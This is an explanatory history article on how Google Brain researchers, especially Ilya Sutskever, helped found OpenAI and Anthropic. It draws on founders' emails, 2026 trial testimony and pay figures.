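# Google Brain alumni in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

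## Google Brain in 2015 and the people who left it

Google Brain was Google's research group for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that uses many-layered neural networks. Google started it in 2011 and merged it with DeepMind, its other AI laboratory, in 2023. Two of Google's main rivals drew founders from the group. Ilya Sutskever left in 2015 to help start OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who for a while sat at neighbouring desks at Brain, both moved to OpenAI and then left to found Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021.

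Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It was the first frontier AI developer to go public, and Google was among the investors in a $26 billion private placement alongside the offering, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. WGCU correctly describes the founders as researchers who broke away from OpenAI, but does not mention the years some of them had spent at Google.

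### How the group began

Early in 2011 Jeff Dean, an engineer who had helped write most of Google's core software, ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who consulted for the company, in an office kitchen. According to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), Ng described a neural network experiment he had helped set up with money from X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Dean gave it the fifth of his working time that Google let employees spend on side projects, and suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. The engineers began calling the project Google Brain. According to *Brain*, a page on X's website, the team had fewer than ten people when it moved from X into Google proper in late 2012. Ng left at about that time, and by 2016 Dean led the group, though without the formal title.

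Dean's interest in neural networks predated the project. In 1990 he wrote an undergraduate thesis on training one network on many processors at once, believing that sixty-four processors would make neural networks useful. He writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that they actually needed about a million times the computing power of 1990.

### What a neural network does

A neural network is a large arithmetical function made of small units, which researchers call neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

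*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation, which is high when the input fits the pattern that the weights pick out and low otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer works on the activations of the one before. In an image network, the first layer learns to respond to edges and the next to shapes such as corners, according to MIT Technology Review. Later layers respond to whole objects.

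Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and runs examples through the network. A program measures the error *L* between the network's output and the right answer, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight the other way:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. With unlabelled data, the "right answer" can be the input itself, which the network has to reproduce. After enough repetitions the network does the task, but its programmers can tell very little about how it does so from its millions of numbers.

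Brain's first well-known result was a single neural network trained across 16,000 processors on random frames from YouTube videos, without labels. Dean said it was about a hundred times larger than earlier networks. Some of its neurons activated strongly for human faces or for cats. Brain's work also improved Google's products. Its speech team replaced part of Google's old recognition system with a neural network and saw the largest improvement in twenty years. Lewis-Kraus attributes these early gains to Google finally paying for the computers and people to try ideas that had been around for decades.

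### DeepMind, computing power and pay

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up with about 50 staff, reportedly for more than $400 million. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program gets only a score as feedback and learns by trial and error which actions raise it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), DeepMind's software had learned to play seven Atari games from the screen and outplayed an expert human at three of them, but the company had not released a product. Brain had started inside Google, which used its networks in Android's speech recognition, photo search and eventually Google Translate. The two groups remained separate until 2023, so a researcher described as "at Google" in 2015 may have belonged to either or to neither.

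Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, estimated in 2014 that the field had only about 50 experts worldwide, many of them still students. The head of Microsoft Research compared their pay to the seven-figure salaries of some first-year quarterbacks in American football. Bengio stayed at his university and said that earning ten times more would not make him happier. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, thought computers, data and staff attracted experts as much as money did. He said Google had asked Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor behind much of the field, whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

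The size of Brain's hardware advantage in 2015 is hard to establish. In a July 2017 email arguing for more hardware, Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, wrote that Brain had around 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, which suit the arithmetic of neural networks), Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of the recipients. The figure for Brain is a competitor's estimate, and it describes 2017 rather than 2015.

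In the same correspondence, however, Sutskever wrote that until shortly before, there had been no way to make many GPUs work together on one experiment. A large cluster therefore let Google run more experiments but not bigger ones, he argued, and a university laboratory could keep up. This is slightly overstated, since Brain had spread its YouTube network over thousands of ordinary processors years earlier. But his own results support the claim. The image network that made his name ran on two GPUs, and his main project at Google ran on eight in a single machine. Google's hardware was probably a weaker reason to turn down an offer from a small new laboratory in 2015 than it was two years later.

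### Sutskever at Google

Sutskever joined Google when it bought DNNresearch, a company he had formed with Hinton and another of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky. In 2012 the three had won ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs, by a margin that startled the field. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million for his work, and Hinton wondered whether he could get more. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, the three formed the company and Hinton auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, taking bids by email from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Google won, paying $44 million according to Fortune (2024), though the announcement at the time, University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), gave no terms. Krizhevsky also moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between the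 company and the university.

DNNresearch had three people and no product. Hinton had assumed that Google wanted its intellectual property. "Turns out they were interested in us," he told Lewis-Kraus. So Google had already paid heavily for Sutskever before it tried to outbid OpenAI for him in 2015.

His most influential work at Google dealt with translation. The neural networks of the time needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size, and sentences have no fixed size. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, got round this with two networks of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory), which takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running record of it. The first network processes an English sentence and condenses it into a list of 8,000 numbers, *v*. The second starts from *v* and produces the French translation word by word, giving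 every word in its vocabulary a probability in the light of *v* and the words already written:

*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∏ₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *v*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The *x*s are the English words, and the *y*s are the French words. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the correct translation more probable.

"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" describes a system trained on 12 million sentence pairs. Five such models working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. A conventional system, which pieced translations together from a statistical table of phrases, scored 33.3 on the same test, and the best published result was 37.0. The researchers could still claim the first clear win for a purely neural system over a phrase-based one on a large translation task. Much of the improvement came from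 feeding in the English words in reverse order, which raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6. The researchers could not fully explain this, but guessed that reversal puts the first English words close to the first French ones, which makes it easier for the model to start learning how the two sentences connect.

The paper credits Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, working outside Google, with being the first to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers. It showed that a large, fairly plain network with enough data could compete with a system that specialists had tuned for years. Sutskever took that conviction to OpenAI. He wrote in 2017 that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train; his translation model had taken about ten. The language models that OpenAI and Anthropic later built use a different design, the Transformer, which Google researchers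 published in 2017, but they also produce text one piece at a time, each conditioned on everything before it.

### Safety research before it was respectable

AI safety research is technical work to keep AI systems from causing harm that their designers did not intend. Such harm is possible because training rewards whatever lowers the error, which may differ from what the designers had in mind. In a harmless case at Google, image software had trouble recognising a dumbbell by itself. Lewis-Kraus reports that the network had learned to detect a dumbbell and an arm together, because all the dumbbells in the training photographs had an arm attached. Adding pictures of dumbbells alone fixed the problem. Safety researchers worry about the same kind of mismatch in systems powerful enough to do damage before anyone notices.

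Few people in machine learning gave AI safety much thought in 2014 and 2015. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation published by Anthropic, the company's founders recall that researchers could not say certain things in 2014. One founder, who had come from physics, blamed the "AI winter", the years in which funding and interest collapsed after inflated promises. He thought it had left AI researchers wary of any large ambition, and nobody can worry about very powerful AI without first believing that it is possible. Another founder asked people in 2016 how to help with safety. Some said that it would take great skill in decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, and others doubted that any dramatic form of AI was coming. Before Amodei, Olah and four co-authors published their 2016 paper on concrete safety problems, one of them talked to 20 researchers at Brain to build support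 for publishing it.

These memories were recorded years later, and they come from people whose company depends on the claim that they saw the danger early. But writing from the time is consistent with them. In January 2014, Bengio was asked what the first company with a true AI might do with its power. He said not to worry, because industry was still far from building one. Nearly three years later, after long reporting inside Brain, Lewis-Kraus wrote that the greatest danger for the moment was biased data.

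### Staff, residents and interns

By 2016 Brain had interns and residents as well as permanent employees. *The Great AI Awakening*, the Benton Institute's extract from Lewis-Kraus's article, mentions both the interns and the residents. Press accounts often refer to "Google alumni" at OpenAI and Anthropic without distinguishing between these groups.

- **Staff** held research or engineering jobs at Brain, usually for years. Sutskever was one.
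- **Residents** spent a paid year learning to do research in the Brain Residency, a training programme that also took people from outside machine learning.
- **Interns** came for a few months, most of them while they were still students.

The labels "intern" and "employee" can mislead in individual cases. Quoc Le, Sutskever's co-author on the translation paper, had been the project's first intern in 2011 and was a Google researcher by 2014. Hinton's first post at Brain was also an internship, because he wanted to leave Toronto for only three months and the contract rules allowed no other arrangement. Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, calls him a "64-year-old intern". Still, a student who spent one summer at Brain is weaker evidence of Google's influence on another laboratory than an employee who ran a line of research there, and counting them together overstates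 Google's contribution.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2011 | Dean joins Ng's neural network project at X, soon known as Google Brain |
| Late 2012 | Brain moves from X into Google's research organisation |
| March 2013 | Google announces its purchase of DNNresearch; Sutskever joins the company |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| September 2014 | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le publish sequence-to-sequence learning |
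| December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding, with Sutskever among the founders |
| June 2016 | Amodei, Olah and four co-authors publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2021 | Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| April 2023 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq at $83 a share and closes the day at $97.17, according to WGCU |

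## How OpenAI recruited Ilya Sutskever against Google's offers

Sutskever had worked at Google for a little over two years when Sam Altman and Elon Musk began planning OpenAI. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups, and Musk headed Tesla and SpaceX. Google tried hard to keep Sutskever, who later confirmed in court that he had turned down $6 million. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its founding, he gave his final agreement to join.

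Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. The lawyers put many of the founders' emails into evidence, and Musk, Brockman, Altman and Sutskever testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The emails are more reliable for dates and sums because the founders wrote them at the time. The testimony covers conversations that were not recorded in writing, but the witnesses were recalling events from more than ten years earlier, and all of them had an interest in how OpenAI's beginnings looked.

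### Altman's email and the Menlo Park dinner

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied within two hours that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

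Altman believed he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Bengio estimated that there were hardly any others. Some of the best known already worked for Google.

A month later Altman had filled in the plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people, and its board would consist of Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator. The value of those shares would not depend on what the researchers built, which Altman hoped would reduce the conflict between their interests and the laboratory's purpose.

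At the trial, Musk testified that Google had had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and he gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Altman testified that he almost did not start the laboratory because Google seemed out of reach, according to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He expressed no such doubt in his May 2015 email, but he was trying to win over a funder.

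Brockman came to the project from outside AI. He had just left Stripe, a payments company he had helped grow from four people to 250, and was teaching himself deep learning. Two friends in the field, Amodei and Olah, told him what to read. In *My path to OpenAI*, an essay he wrote within about a year of leaving Stripe, Brockman describes a dinner that Altman arranged in Menlo Park, California, around July 2015. The guest list included Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano, Sutskever, Musk, Altman and a few others.

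Neither Amodei nor Olah joined OpenAI at its launch, but John Schulman became one of its first researchers, and Brockman knew Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt from college. The Concrete Problems paper, written in 2016, had six authors, five of whom had some tie to OpenAI's founders before the laboratory existed.

The guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what it would take to get there, but they talked mostly about what kind of organisation could make it beneficial. Brockman recalls them reasoning that it had to be a non-profit, because any other incentive would compete with its mission. It also had to do cutting-edge research, since the best way to predict the future was to invent it, and that required the best researchers in the world. The plan therefore depended on whether a new laboratory could attract them, which the guests concluded was "not obviously impossible".

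On this reasoning, the plan depended on hiring somebody of Sutskever's standing. Brockman met him for the first time that evening and thought he was clearly a technical expert, who could always explain in detail what current systems could and could not do. A footnote to the essay gives Sutskever's answer when Brockman asked him to define supervised deep learning. He described it as a way to solve almost any problem of the form "map X to Y", where Y could be a category or a whole sentence. Altman drove Brockman back to San Francisco afterwards, and Brockman volunteered to work on the project full-time.

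Brockman described Musk's behavior at the dinner less favorably in court than in his essay. Musk arrived an hour late, according to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that Musk also asked the table whether they thought Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was evil. Brockman mentions neither detail in the essay, where he recalls how inquisitive Musk was and how closely he listened to other people. Both accounts may well be accurate, but Brockman wrote the essay when Musk was OpenAI's main backer and testified when Musk was suing him.

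### The offers of November 2015

That autumn Brockman took the researchers he hoped to hire to an offsite in the Napa Valley. He later told the court about a trip before the launch, probably this one, on which the group enjoyed talking so much that they did not notice spending an hour and a half in traffic. As a defendant, he had good reason to present OpenAI as the work of a happy group rather than of Musk. Still, a researcher with a well-paid job would want to know who his new colleagues would be, and an offsite let him find out before signing anything.

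The emails that followed show that Sutskever was helping to plan a competitor to Google three weeks before he finally agreed to leave the company. On 20 November Altman told Musk that the board of "YC AI", as the project was then called, would consist of the two of them and Sutskever. Two days later Brockman wrote that he, Altman and Sutskever were trying to think of a better name.

Brockman attached the offer letter he had been using, with a salary of $175,000. Musk objected mainly to the $100 million in funding mentioned in the draft announcement. He thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion. Musk promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. He also wanted each offer to include a cash bonus, paid out over time, that recruits could exchange for shares in Y Combinator or possibly SpaceX.

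The billion-dollar promise probably mattered more to recruits than the bonus. A researcher who left Google for a non-profit with one year's funding risked ending up without a laboratory, and a public commitment from Musk reduced that risk. It did not raise the salary, however. On 8 December Musk drafted an opening for the announcement in which he admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and said he hoped the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people.

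### The day of the announcement

At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the laboratory. He wrote that DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the main annual machine learning conference. He asked whether he could raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, mainly to show that OpenAI would look after them.

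Musk did not answer the question about pay. He asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain, and said he had told his assistant that this was his top priority at any hour. Altman replied at 12:15 that Sutskever had just given his word. The news was due out at 1:30.

Brockman's testimony closely matches this. According to Local News Matters, he testified that over several conversations Sutskever more than once agreed to leave Google and then wavered. As the announcement deadline approached, Brockman pressed him for a commitment, and Sutskever said yes in a last-minute text message. Brockman was under oath, but he was speaking from memory and the story reflects well on him. But Altman's email is independent evidence that the final yes came within about two hours of the launch.

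According to the usual account, OpenAI also delayed its announcement while Sutskever decided whether to join. The emails from those weeks mention no earlier date. They show that the founders had a draft announcement by 22 November, that they were still rewriting its opening on 8 December, and that Musk did not know on the morning of the launch whether Sutskever was coming. It is plausible that OpenAI waited for Sutskever, but the rewriting would have taken time anyway.

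That afternoon Musk congratulated the new team, Sutskever among them, and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". The founders raised salaries the next day. According to an email Brockman wrote in February 2016, they gave everyone on the founding team another $100,000, the bottom of the range Altman had suggested, and in return asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

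### What Google offered and what OpenAI paid

Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that Sutskever, testifying on 11 May 2026, confirmed he had turned down a $6 million salary from Google to join OpenAI. That figure probably included shares, since large technology companies pay their senior researchers mostly in shares.

| Amount a year | What it was | Evidence |
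|---|---|---|
| $175,000 | Salary in OpenAI's standard offer letter | Brockman's email, November 2015 |
| $275,000 | Founding team's salary after the launch, before shares | Brockman's email, February 2016 |
| More than $1.9 million | OpenAI's actual pay to Sutskever in 2016 | OpenAI's tax filing |
| $6 million | Google's offer to Sutskever | Sutskever's testimony, May 2026 |

There is no reason to think that Sutskever ever worked on the terms of OpenAI's standard letter, which would have meant a pay cut of 97 per cent from Google's offer. When Brockman explained the founding team's pay to Musk in February 2016, he listed Sutskever, himself and Trevor Blackwell, of Y Combinator, separately as "special cases", and did not set out their terms. As a non-profit, OpenAI had to disclose what it paid its best-paid staff, and Sutskever's pay for 2016 was more than ten times the standard salary. He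 seems to have given up about two-thirds of what Google was offering, or more than $4 million a year, but he was still highly paid.

The other founding researchers also got shares in Y Combinator, 0.25 per cent of the company each. Brockman explained how he valued such grants. Staff would be unable to sell for about eight years, so he took 20 per cent off the expected value for every year of waiting. A holding of 0.12 per cent that he expected to be worth $750,000 in the end therefore counted as

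$750,000 × 0.8⁸ ≈ $125,000

in the year he granted it. On the same arithmetic 0.25 per cent was worth about $260,000 at the time, and perhaps $1.6 million eventually. Even someone who believed the eventual figure would have been comparing a single grant with an offer several times larger that Google was prepared to pay every year.

No Google document in the published record confirms the $6 million, and Sutskever was recalling it a decade later. He also testified that he held a stake in OpenAI worth roughly $7 billion, so he was not a disinterested witness, though it is hard to see how the exact size of Google's offer would have helped either side. An email Brockman wrote in February 2016 supports Sutskever's account that the offer was large. OpenAI was then interviewing Ian Goodfellow, another Brain researcher, and Brockman worried about what would happen if Google began offering "the numbers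 they threw at Ilya". He did not say what those numbers were. In the same email he put Goodfellow's existing pay at Google at $765,000 a year, mostly in shares, and an informal offer from Facebook's laboratory to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, at about $1.25 million.

Google's offer to Sutskever was several times the going rate for a leading researcher. This was consistent with its earlier spending, since it had reportedly paid $44 million to acquire him and his two colleagues in 2013.

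### Google or DeepMind

Altman's warning on the day of the launch was about DeepMind, but according to the trial reports, Google bid for Sutskever, who worked at Brain, a separate group. Local News Matters mistakenly places him at DeepMind. Read alongside Altman's email, that error could easily suggest that DeepMind was trying to keep one of its own people.

OpenAI's founders distinguished between Google and DeepMind. In his February email, Brockman called Goodfellow the best person on Brain and another researcher, Alex Graves, a "DeepMind loyalist". He wrote that Google had made the offers to Sutskever. Most likely, Google was raising its offer to keep Sutskever while DeepMind was approaching OpenAI's recruits in general.

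The evidence for DeepMind's campaign is weaker. Altman was repeating something he had just heard about offers DeepMind had not yet made. The one DeepMind offer in Brockman's February list went to "John", presumably Schulman. It totalled $250,000 a year, and he thought he could negotiate it up to $300,000. That is much less than "massive", and $250,000 was less than OpenAI paid its founding team after the rise. DeepMind may have offered other people more.

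Altman had another reason to name DeepMind as the threat. He was writing to Musk, who saw Hassabis's laboratory as the great danger. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped". An email about DeepMind was a good way to get money out of Musk quickly. There is no sign that Altman invented the threat, but Altman's email is weak evidence about which part of Google was bidding for whom.

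### Who persuaded Sutskever

Musk claims most of the credit. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He said he recruited Sutskever while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. In interviews, Musk has described the contest as between himself and Hassabis. Both accounts could be true, since Page and Hassabis might each have made their case to Sutskever.

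The emails support part of Musk's claim. He promised the money, wanted the best researchers at almost any price, and offered to call undecided candidates himself. He may also have chosen the name, because Brockman asked for his suggestions in November and by 8 December Musk's draft called the laboratory OpenAI. The emails give less support to his claim that the idea was his. He may have talked about such a project before May 2015, but the written proposal came from Altman, and Musk's first response to it was lukewarm.

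On 11 December, Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had said yes. His message is the most telling document on the recruitment, because he would hardly have needed to ask if he had been conducting the decisive negotiation. He also offered to call anyone who was uncertain, which suggests that he was willing to make such calls, and he may have called Sutskever earlier. But Altman had the answer, and Brockman, by his own account, had obtained it.

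Sutskever also had doubts about Musk. Lopatto and Lawler quote text messages in which he told Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, that he worried the work would become very stressful, and that it would be hard to stop this because Musk would be paying for everything. The messages probably date from before the launch, since he wrote about the laboratory as a future project. They are evidence against the view that Musk's personal persuasion was the main reason Sutskever joined, though they also confirm that he was counting on Musk's money.

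Brockman's account is biased too. He told the court that he had been in the middle of the effort to recruit Sutskever, at a time when his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and Musk's lawyers were arguing that he had done little to deserve it. Overall, the emails support his account of the last few days. They don't show whether Sutskever would have listened to him without Musk's billion-dollar promise behind the offer, and I doubt any document could.

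Musk testified that hiring Sutskever ended his friendship with Page. The two had been close and used to argue late into the night about the dangers of AI. During one argument, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who puts the human species ahead of intelligent machines. Musk told the jury that OpenAI essentially came about because of that discussion. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before Altman's email.

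What ended Musk and Page's friendship is less clear. The New York Times quoted Musk as calling the insult "the last straw". At the trial he said that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever, and Fortune (2023) had already described Sutskever as a big reason for the break. Perhaps the argument damaged the friendship and the hire ended it. That would suggest Page blamed Musk for the loss of Sutskever, but he could have done so because Musk was the best-known person behind OpenAI, without knowing who had persuaded Sutskever to join.

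On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had brought his lawsuit too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict therefore does not establish which account of the recruitment is true.

### Sutskever's reasons

Lawyers questioned Sutskever about his decision to join OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. But the press was much more interested in his part in Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023. Observer's account of his testimony mentions the $6 million offer but not why he refused it. His motives must be inferred from what he wrote in the two years after he joined.

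OpenAI's promise to publish its research may have attracted Sutskever, but he did not think it should always share everything. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, somebody sent Musk an article arguing that openness could be dangerous in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If a safe system were also harder to build than an unsafe one, published research would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe one first. Sutskever did not dispute this, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was right, if only because it helped with recruitment.

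If Sutskever had left Google for the sake of open publication, he would not have written that within a month. He evidently cared more about who would control AI and who would benefit from it, which was also what the argument at the Menlo Park dinner was about. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that he thought everyone on the team was "motivated by the mission". Altman wanted to reassure Musk, who was a donor, but the size of the offers that people were turning down makes his claim easier to believe.

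In 2017, when Musk was demanding control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the laboratory's goal was to make the future good and to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work). They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they told Musk it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

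## Other researchers who moved between Google and OpenAI

Sutskever was apparently the only founding member of OpenAI who left a staff job at Google to join it. The other founders' ties to Google ranged from several internships to no connection. Over the next three years, researchers moved in both directions between the companies, and some who had left Google returned within a year or two.

### The nine founding members

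On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced nine founding members: Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven research engineers and scientists. The count below leaves out Altman and Musk, who were co-chairs, and five outside advisers.

| Founding member | Tie to Google before the launch |
|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Staff at Brain, 2013 to 2015 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About a year at Brain as an intern |
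| Andrej Karpathy | Internships at Brain (2011), Google Research (2013) and DeepMind (2015) |
| Durk Kingma | Summers of 2014 and 2015 at DeepMind; a Google doctoral fellowship |
| John Schulman | A job offer from DeepMind; no confirmed work there |
| Greg Brockman | None known; came from Stripe |
| Trevor Blackwell | None known; came from Y Combinator |
| Vicki Cheung | None known |
| Pamela Vagata | None known |

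"None known" is weaker than "none", particularly for Cheung and Vagata, whose earlier employers OpenAI did not mention.

Zaremba was finishing a doctorate at New York University. He said on Y Combinator's podcast that during his studies he had spent a year at Brain and another at Facebook's AI laboratory, publishing papers at both. NYU Courant's *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI* describes the two stays as internships.

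Karpathy lists three internships on his website. In 2011, when the group was just starting, he worked at what he calls "(baby) Google Brain" on learning from unlabelled videos. In 2013 he trained networks on labelled YouTube videos at Google Research, and in 2015 he joined DeepMind's deep reinforcement learning team. In the spring of 2016, OpenAI's *Team++* gave the organisation's two research priorities as unsupervised learning, which does without labels, and reinforcement learning. Karpathy had worked on both at Google, though university laboratories were working on them too.

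Kingma had not worked at Brain. He was a doctoral student in Amsterdam, and he describes his two summers at DeepMind as collaborations. He was already known for Adam, a training method that adapts the step size separately for each weight. Google had given him its first European doctoral fellowship in deep learning. Stackforce's *Durk Kingma* dates the fellowship from June 2015 to May 2016, so by those dates Google was still supporting his studies when he helped found OpenAI.

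One of the nine founding members had been on Google's staff, and three more had worked in its laboratories as students, so the claim that Google's staff built OpenAI is wrong about the founding team. Four of the five founders best known as researchers had spent time at a Google laboratory, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI owed much to Google in particular. The field was small and Google took on students every summer, so almost any strong group of young deep learning researchers would have included a few former Google interns. Zaremba's ties to Facebook were as strong as his ties to Google.

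### The late offers to Zaremba

At the Napa Valley offsite, Brockman asked ten researchers to join and gave them three weeks to decide. Nine accepted. Large companies then heard about the project and made the recruits late offers. "The amount of money was borderline crazy," Zaremba said in the spring of 2016. He estimated that the offers he received were two or three times his market value.

He did not say how much each company had offered. According to NYU Courant, he turned down both Google and Facebook. If he meant Facebook's informal offer of about $1.25 million a year, his usual market value was roughly $420,000 to $625,000, still far above what OpenAI paid its founding team.

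The money put him off. He respected both companies, but he felt they were trying to stop OpenAI at least as much as to hire him, which made the new laboratory more attractive. Sutskever said in the same period that Google had made a very compelling case for staying, but that he chose OpenAI partly for the strength of the group and "to a very large extent, because of its mission". Both men were promoting a new employer to the press, though they had turned down a lot of money to join it.

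At OpenAI, Zaremba worked on robotics, building on DeepMind's research but doubting that it was enough. On the podcast, he credited DeepMind with the first results on computer games, although learning a simple Atari game took the equivalent of about three years of play. Unlike a game, making scrambled eggs gives a robot no score to learn from. Somebody has to decide how much credit the robot gets for moving its hand towards the pan, cracking the egg or frying it for long enough, and nobody can reset a kitchen thousands of times. He chose robotics because it would force researchers to deal with these problems.

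### OpenAI's first hires

OpenAI's posts welcoming new staff extend the count to early 2017. Four of them (*Team++*, Brockman's *Team update* of May 2016, an August 2016 post by OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Team update* of early 2017) name 37 non-temporary hires, including interns who later became permanent. Adding the nine founders makes 46. OpenAI put its team at 45 in the last post, so the list seems close to complete.

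At least four of the 37 had worked at Google. Goodfellow, Amodei and Yaroslav Bulatov came from Brain, and Jeremy Schlatter had been a Google engineer. Bulatov had also worked on Street View, where he designed the first system to outperform people at reading house numbers in photographs. Many of the others came from universities or companies such as Dropbox and Stripe.

The count of four is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't mention Google when it welcomed Goodfellow and may have left out other people's time there too. Even so, former Brain staff probably made up about a tenth of OpenAI in early 2017. They had more influence than that share suggests, since one of them directed the research.

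### Ian Goodfellow's year away

Goodfellow was famous for inventing the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both, and the fakes become more convincing.

Goodfellow had been an intern at Google in 2013 and joined Brain's staff around the time he finished his doctorate under Bengio. AppleInsider's *Apple exec who departed over office return policy joins up with Google* dates the end of his first period on the staff to 2015, but Brockman's email shows that Google was still paying him in February 2016. Goodfellow told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the San Francisco Bay Area. Brockman planned to offer him the founding team's terms, and Musk told Brockman to offer more.

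Ian Goodfellow left Google in March 2016 and returned in March 2017, after 11 months at OpenAI, according to his Wikipedia article. One online commenter claimed that he returned because Google's researchers were more interested than OpenAI's in the security of deep learning. Another, who said he had asked Goodfellow in person, wrote that Goodfellow returned because OpenAI had many reinforcement learning researchers but few who worked on GANs, and because the people he spoke to by video every day were all at Brain.

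The second explanation is more convincing because it comes from someone who claims to have asked and it fits OpenAI's emphasis on reinforcement learning, but it is still hearsay. OpenAI did have some expertise in the area, since it had hired Alec Radford, who created a well-known image-generating network, at the same time as Goodfellow. The first explanation may also contain some truth. ITU's *Ian Goodfellow* records that, back at Brain, he led a group on adversarial machine learning, which studies how an attacker can make a network fail, for instance by slightly altering an image, and how to defend against this. He left Google again in 2019, for Apple.

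### Tom Brown and Geoffrey Irving

Tom Brown came to OpenAI from outside Google. He had been co-founder and chief technology officer of Grouper, a start-up that arranged drinks between two groups of three friends, and OpenAI listed him among its new staff in early 2017. He then moved to Brain, where, according to The Org's *Tom Brown*, he designed attacks and defences with Goodfellow's group. Goodfellow had left OpenAI in March 2017, so Brown may have followed him, but neither man has confirmed it. Brown was back at OpenAI in 2018. He later led the engineering of its language model GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic.

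Brown is a Brain alumnus, but unlike the typical Google researcher who left for a start-up, he had worked at OpenAI before he joined Google. He stayed at Google for a short time, then returned to OpenAI with experience in security research.

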